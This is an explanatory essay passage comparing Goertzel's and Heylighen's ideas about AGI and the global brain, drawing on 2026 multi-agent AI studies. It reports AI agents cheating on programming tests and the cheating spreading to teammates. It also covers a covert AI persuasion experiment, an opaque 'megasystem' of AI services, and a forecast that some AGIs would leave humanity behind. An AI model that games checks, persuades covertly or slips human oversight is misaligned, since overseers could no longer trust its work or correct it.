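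Agents running the main model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

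Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when they gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. But in a separate team experiment, 82% of agents ignored a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

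These agents shared a record of their work, and in some experiments a chat, but they had no common mind, so they were not a mindplex. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Still, a mindplex would connect its members far more closely, which would give bad habits more ways to spread. Goertzel and Pitt's community would need members that resist bad examples, as Claude did, and a way to warn the group before it accepts a mistake.

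### Goertzel's case in 2025 and 2026

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025), Goertzel responded to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He argued that AGI would not be a random mind, because it is emerging within an "evolving global brain" of people and computers, and people can choose its design, its owners and its early work. He also argued that intelligence and values tend to develop together, citing mammals as both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. This is weak evidence, because mammals also raise their young, which may explain their compassion better than their intelligence does.

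By then his case relied heavily on decentralisation. He argued that an AGI governed by thousands or millions of people would be less likely to have narrow, destructive goals, and called this "technically safer" for the same reasons that open-source software is often safer than closed software. But programmers can usually fix an ordinary bug after someone finds it, and a dangerous AGI might not leave time for that. A system without an owner would also be hard to stop. Decentralised groups struggle even with much smaller tasks. Attendees at an October 2025 conference on beneficial AGI, where Goertzel spoke, had trouble organising their own sessions, and Mindplex's review of the event, *Five of the Best* (2025), concluded that "decentralisation is hard".

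In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), Liron Shapira questioned Goertzel about these claims on the podcast Doom Debates. Goertzel expected human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities within another six to twelve months. He thought it might take that long only because a sensible AGI would be careful about changing itself. He expected superintelligent AIs to then form a well-coordinated mindplex, since minds that share ideas freely can solve more problems than minds that compete. He accepted that such a mindplex could be malevolent.

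Goertzel worried most about the period before superintelligence, when governments and companies would try to use early AGIs for their own ends. His theory is also weakest for this period. He said he had found a mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence, if people built it in the right way, would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had no such argument for an AGI at roughly the human level, which would be much less able to predict those effects. He also had not convinced himself that an AGI with bad values would outgrow them.

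For this period, Goertzel relied on good design and what he compared to good parenting. In his view, an AGI should have compassion among its top goals from the start and grow up doing useful work with people. Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is inborn, and said that engineers would have to build it into an AGI.

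Goertzel's team had begun to see the difficulty in practice. OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that can rewrite its own code, sometimes misunderstood what its users wanted or disabled itself. The team now has it test each change on a copy first. OmegaClaw did not yet have the compassionate goal system that Goertzel planned for it, and he did not consider it intelligent enough to be dangerous. He also said its Internet connection was part of what made it capable, so he saw little value in studying such a system in isolation.

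In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, criticised the proposal and called the thesis that everyone would die "extremely incorrect". He had told Shapira that he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, because he expected his own team to reach AGI before its rivals. If he is wrong about who will reach AGI first, speeding up would only bring forward the arms race he fears.

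## Where do Goertzel and Heylighen disagree?

Heylighen's global brain is a problem-solver made up of everyone on Earth and the tools that help them process information. In the 2011 H+ Magazine interview, he told Goertzel that it pools what its members know and suggests what to do when a person or group does not know. It organises itself because nobody could design the whole of something so complex, but people can build parts of it, as the makers of the Web and Wikipedia did.

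Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, argued that the superhuman intelligence of the Singularity would extend across all the people and artifacts that the Internet connects, rather than sit in a single AI system. He thought it could have practical versions of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence within a few decades. He admitted many dangers on the way, but offered this scenario to balance gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

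Heylighen and Goertzel have often worked together. Heylighen organised the 2001 workshop partly at Goertzel's suggestion, and Ben and Ted Goertzel edited *The End of the Beginning*, which includes Heylighen's chapter "Return to Eden?". The book also contains *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a discussion that is very probably about this chapter, with Goertzel as the likely critic. The critic praises the chapter for making a benevolent global brain plausible, but sees no strong argument that this outcome is more likely than a disaster in which individual AGIs become superintelligent and dominant first.

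Goertzel recalled that people at the 2001 workshop disagreed mainly about whether the global brain already existed or had to emerge through some great change, and about whether it would form by itself or someone would have to engineer it. Heylighen placed himself in the middle on both questions. Goertzel's plans depend much more on a great change and on engineering.

### Does the global brain need a centre?

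Heylighen accepted Baars's account of the human brain, in which only one problem at a time gets full attention. But he saw no reason for the global brain to develop this bottleneck, since billions of people and their computers can work on many hard problems at once.

Goertzel replied that the network of 2011 was not organised to tackle problems vastly harder than an individual could, and that a network that did so might need to concentrate its efforts as a brain does. Heylighen agreed that this was worth investigating, and that some news, such as an emerging pandemic, might have to reach everyone, but he thought most messages should travel only as far as they matter. A revolution in the Middle East concerns people in the region and decision makers elsewhere, but probably not farmers in Latin America. Goertzel pointed out that this kind of broadcasting has no common hub, and he wanted to build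 one with an advanced AI.

Groups of AI agents offer a small test of the two views. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that coordinated for every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. On the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. Agents in larger teams also left more of the work to others. In teams of four, 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents did something, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen.

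These results favour a centre, but some remedies worked without one. When agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline, Opus 5 agents that all knew the order of priority did about as well as a team with a leader, and better than the coordinator. At the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

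The clinic also provided some support for stigmergy, Heylighen's favourite method of coordination, in which people leave traces in a shared place that prompt others to add to them, as Wikipedia's editors do. All the clinic agents could read shared patient notes. Opus 5 teams that had only the notes and calendar succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could also send messages.

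The clinic teams had at most 52 agents, so these experiments are weak evidence about a network of billions. The coordinator also replaced the users' separate agents, whereas Goertzel's mediating AGI would work among people who keep their own minds. The team leader is closer to Goertzel's AGI, and it did help with the computing budget at every team size.

A hub can also do harm by telling everyone the same thing. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

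*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. With one model, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents received no number in their instructions, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different number, which helped them make different choices.

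A broadcast works in Baars's model because each part of the mind does something different with it. Copies of one AI model may all react alike, so a hub connecting them should probably send different messages to different members. This is closer to Heylighen's selective broadcasting than to a single broadcast to everyone, though a central AGI could still do the selecting.

### Is the intelligence in the network or in the AGI?

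Goertzel expected someone, perhaps his own team, to create a human-level AGI on a fairly small network of computers, with the Internet as a "background resource". Heylighen thought the background mattered more than the AGI. He argued that the AGI could not solve many real problems without the vast store of data that people had put online. He also held that real intelligence arises only through constant interaction with a complex world, and that the practical way to get enough interaction was to use every available person with a smartphone, along with sensors and machines built into the surroundings. The AGI would therefore have to extend its "feelers" into the whole global brain.

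Heylighen's example was Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which he suspected would be of little use without its huge database of human knowledge. Goertzel agreed about Watson but said it was not an AGI, because it only matched questions to answers people had already written. He said a real AGI would use what it read in its own thinking, perhaps reach ideas unlike anything in its sources, and even question whether 1 + 1 = 2.

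Language models have since provided some support for both Goertzel and Heylighen. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing and would know very little without it, as Heylighen expected. But they learned a great deal from stored text before they had much contact with the world, which counts against his claim that intelligence needs constant interaction.

The models also improved far faster than the stock of human writing grew, so much of the gain must have come from larger models and better training. The models now go beyond what people have written. As Paliskara and colleagues mention, OpenAI used many agents working together to produce its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Goertzel had expected original work like this from an AGI, but one with a design more like OpenCog's.

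The two men's explanations for the failure of the Semantic Web also look good in hindsight. The Semantic Web was a plan to label the content of web pages so that machines could reason about it, and Heylighen had forecast something similar in 1996. Goertzel thought it failed because authors had no immediate reason to add the labels, and he thought a powerful enough AI could do the work for them. Heylighen thought the labels were too rigid for a world in which meanings are vague and depend on context. Language models avoid both problems by learning from ordinary sentences.

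It is hard to say which is more intelligent, an AGI or the network around it. Heylighen thought no single scale could compare such different systems. A hedgehog can solve some problems that a magpie cannot, and vice versa. Goertzel cited the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as a weighted average of how well a system does on all possible problems. He accepted that the answer then depends on the weights.

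Suppose an AGI solves 90% of mathematical problems and 40% of everyday local ones, while the human network solves 60% and 80%.

| Weight on mathematics | AGI's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 70 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 65 |

The network scores higher than the AGI if all abilities are weighted equally, but lower if mathematics is given more weight. Goertzel noted that the weights stop mattering once one system is better at everything. Heylighen's view is therefore easiest to defend while people can still do some things that AI cannot.

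### Will progress level off?

Heylighen expected the change to follow an S-curve, in which growth is nearly exponential at first, then roughly constant, and finally stops for a time. He said in 2011 that the constant phase might already have begun. He felt that since about 2000, change had overwhelmed people so much that they had become less creative and less able to adapt. He believed that the basic infrastructure of the global brain already existed and mainly needed wider use and refinement. He still expected a radically higher level of intelligence in the near term, but not superintelligent, autonomous computers or an almost infinite speed of progress.

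Goertzel expected superintelligent computers and extremely rapid progress. He saw the global brain as part of the Singularity, while Heylighen saw it more as an alternative.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as unlimited exponential growth. In the following example, both curves start at 1 and initially double at almost the same rate, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Doubling periods | Unlimited growth | S-curve |
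|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Someone who measured both after five periods could hardly tell which had a ceiling. Rapid progress in 2026 therefore cannot prove that AI will never level off, but it counts against Heylighen's suggestion that innovation had already stopped accelerating by 2011. AI went from answering quiz questions to producing new mathematics in fifteen years, with much of the progress in the last few. Paliskara and colleagues also cite a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code, a single AI programming tool, would write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

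Heylighen may have been more right about society than about technology. Goertzel himself thought that people can absorb and pass on change only at a limited rate, so he concluded that AIs closely tied to people would progress more slowly than other AIs.

### Do people stay free?

Heylighen's answer on freedom was that people would get "as much (or as little) as you want". He compared the global brain to a search engine, which ranks its results. A person in a hurry can take the first result, and someone who wants to think can keep scrolling. He also thought the system should be able to explain its ranking of the options, so that people could reject its reasons.

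Goertzel objected that nobody has time to examine every influence on their unconscious mind. He thought the surroundings that already influence people were fairly chaotic, whereas a mature global brain might influence them coherently and intentionally. He suspected that people would then feel as free as before but be less free.

Heylighen doubted that the present environment was so chaotic. Culture already determines which side of the road people drive on, how they greet one another and most of what they believe, and they rarely notice. He thought of culture as a slower global brain. He expected the new one's influence to be easier to examine, because it would keep a record of the information behind its suggestions. He had questioned his own assumptions since he was 14, and had little fear of becoming the global brain's slave.

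Goertzel pointed out that he and Heylighen had grown up before the network became prominent. People who grew up inside it might never develop the habit of questioning it. The network could offer freedom to the few who wanted it while making nearly everyone else stop wanting freedom. He was not certain, since the Internet had also helped eccentric people find one another. This objection is better than the one about unconscious influence, because Heylighen's answer assumes that people's wish for freedom is independent of the global brain.

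Goertzel and Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a problem. Search engines and online shops keep their ranking methods secret, so it is hard to tell whether someone paid for a high position. Heylighen called this secrecy a major obstacle to a true global brain.

An older exchange between Goertzel and Heylighen also bears on freedom. In *Francis Heylighen*, a profile of his colleague, Goertzel recalled worrying in June 2000 that human bodies are better suited to nature than to computers. Heylighen answered that the Internet would adapt to people faster than people adapted to it. This adaptation might make the Internet more comfortable to use, but a network that adapts quickly to human instincts can also exploit them.

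In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), Schneider argues that a global brain could threaten freedom even if nobody built a central AGI. Schneider's Global Brain Argument holds that the networks AI forms with people, cloud services and everyday devices develop goals and act somewhat like agents. Schneider's "AI Megasystem Control Problem" is that AI services from different companies may organise themselves into a larger system that nobody understands, and methods for making one AI safe may not work on it. Heylighen counted on self-organisation to produce a helpful and open system, but if Schneider is right, it could just as well produce an opaque one.

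Recent experiments suggest that hidden influence is weaker than Goertzel feared, at least from a single chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

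| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The hidden persuader had to wait for the subject to come up, so some people may have encountered few of its arguments. A mediating AGI would have many more opportunities to persuade, because it could influence which subjects came up, which words people used and what their friends had read. Eight weeks is also too short to test Goertzel's point about people who grow up with the network.

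The large effect of open persuasion does not prove Heylighen right either. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. Heylighen's global brain would respect freedom if people actually inspected its reasons.

People may be less inclined to question opinions when they know a machine is giving them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in arguing with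 it. Heylighen expected people to find the global brain's opinions easier to question because they would know those opinions were not their own. In these experiments, believing the other side was an AI had the opposite effect.

There is still little sign of mass persuasion by AI outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, noted that in studies the best models now change people's views more than champion debaters do, but found no evidence of a comparable effect outside them.

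### Will AI stay with humanity?

In 2011 Goertzel expected AGIs to divide into two groups. Some would stay closely connected to people and the global brain and, because of that connection, advance at an impressive but fairly modest pace. Others would use humanity and the global brain to get started, then leave them behind and develop in ways people could not understand. He saw no clear reason why this had to destroy humanity. He also expected AGIs to dominate the global brain's activity once they became more intelligent than people.

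*The Consciousness Explosion* (Goertzel and Montes, 2024) described a different route, in which the global brain itself, "rather than any individual AGI", would become superintelligent. Goertzel thought the prospect of a machine takeover would look very different if people became machines slowly enough to feel they were becoming a new kind of humanity.

This change is real but partial. Goertzel already expected in 2011 that the first superintelligent computers would have close ties to the global brain. The book changes which system becomes superintelligent, but it does not rule out that some AIs will leave later, and it predicts an enormous variety of minds after the Singularity. In 2026 Goertzel still talked about superintelligent AIs forming a mindplex with one another, which they could do without people.

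The 2011 forecast greatly weakens the claim that ties to humanity make AI safer. If some AGIs leave, those ties protect people only until they go. The AGIs that stay would also advance more slowly, so they might be unable to restrain the ones that left. Goertzel would have to show that an AGI learns to care about people while it is among them and keeps caring after it leaves.

The later version does better on this point, because no single AGI would become superintelligent apart from people. But it depends on people remaining an important part of the global brain and on the merger being slow. That is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's 2026 forecast that AGI would far surpass the human level within a year of reaching it. Few people could merge with machines in that time, and hardly any could do so gradually.

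Goertzel also drew optimism from the work of David Weinbaum (known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas. Both worked at the Global Brain Institute, which Heylighen's research centre, CLEA, created with a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) compared their theory of "open-ended intelligence" with the warnings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Goertzel's reading, Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat an AI as something that maximises a reward, which could be disastrous if the reward is foolish. Weinbaum and Veitas see intelligence as a process of development in which a mind and its surroundings keep changing each other, and the mind can outgrow its earlier goals.

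Goertzel concluded that the dangers look smaller from this point of view, and that his opponents had often treated a possible disaster as a likely one. An open-ended AI would be less likely to pursue one foolish goal forever, but it could also outgrow a good goal, such as helping people or staying with them.

Heylighen gave a more practical reason why AI would stay, which is that it would need the data, senses and hands that the global brain provides. In 2011 people provided most of these, but he also counted automatic sensors and machines as parts of the network, and AI now does more of the network's work. Undark's review (2026) of Robert Wright's book *The God Test* quotes his prediction of a global brain whose neurons are increasingly AIs as well as human brains. An AI in such a network could remain part of Heylighen's global brain while needing people less and less.
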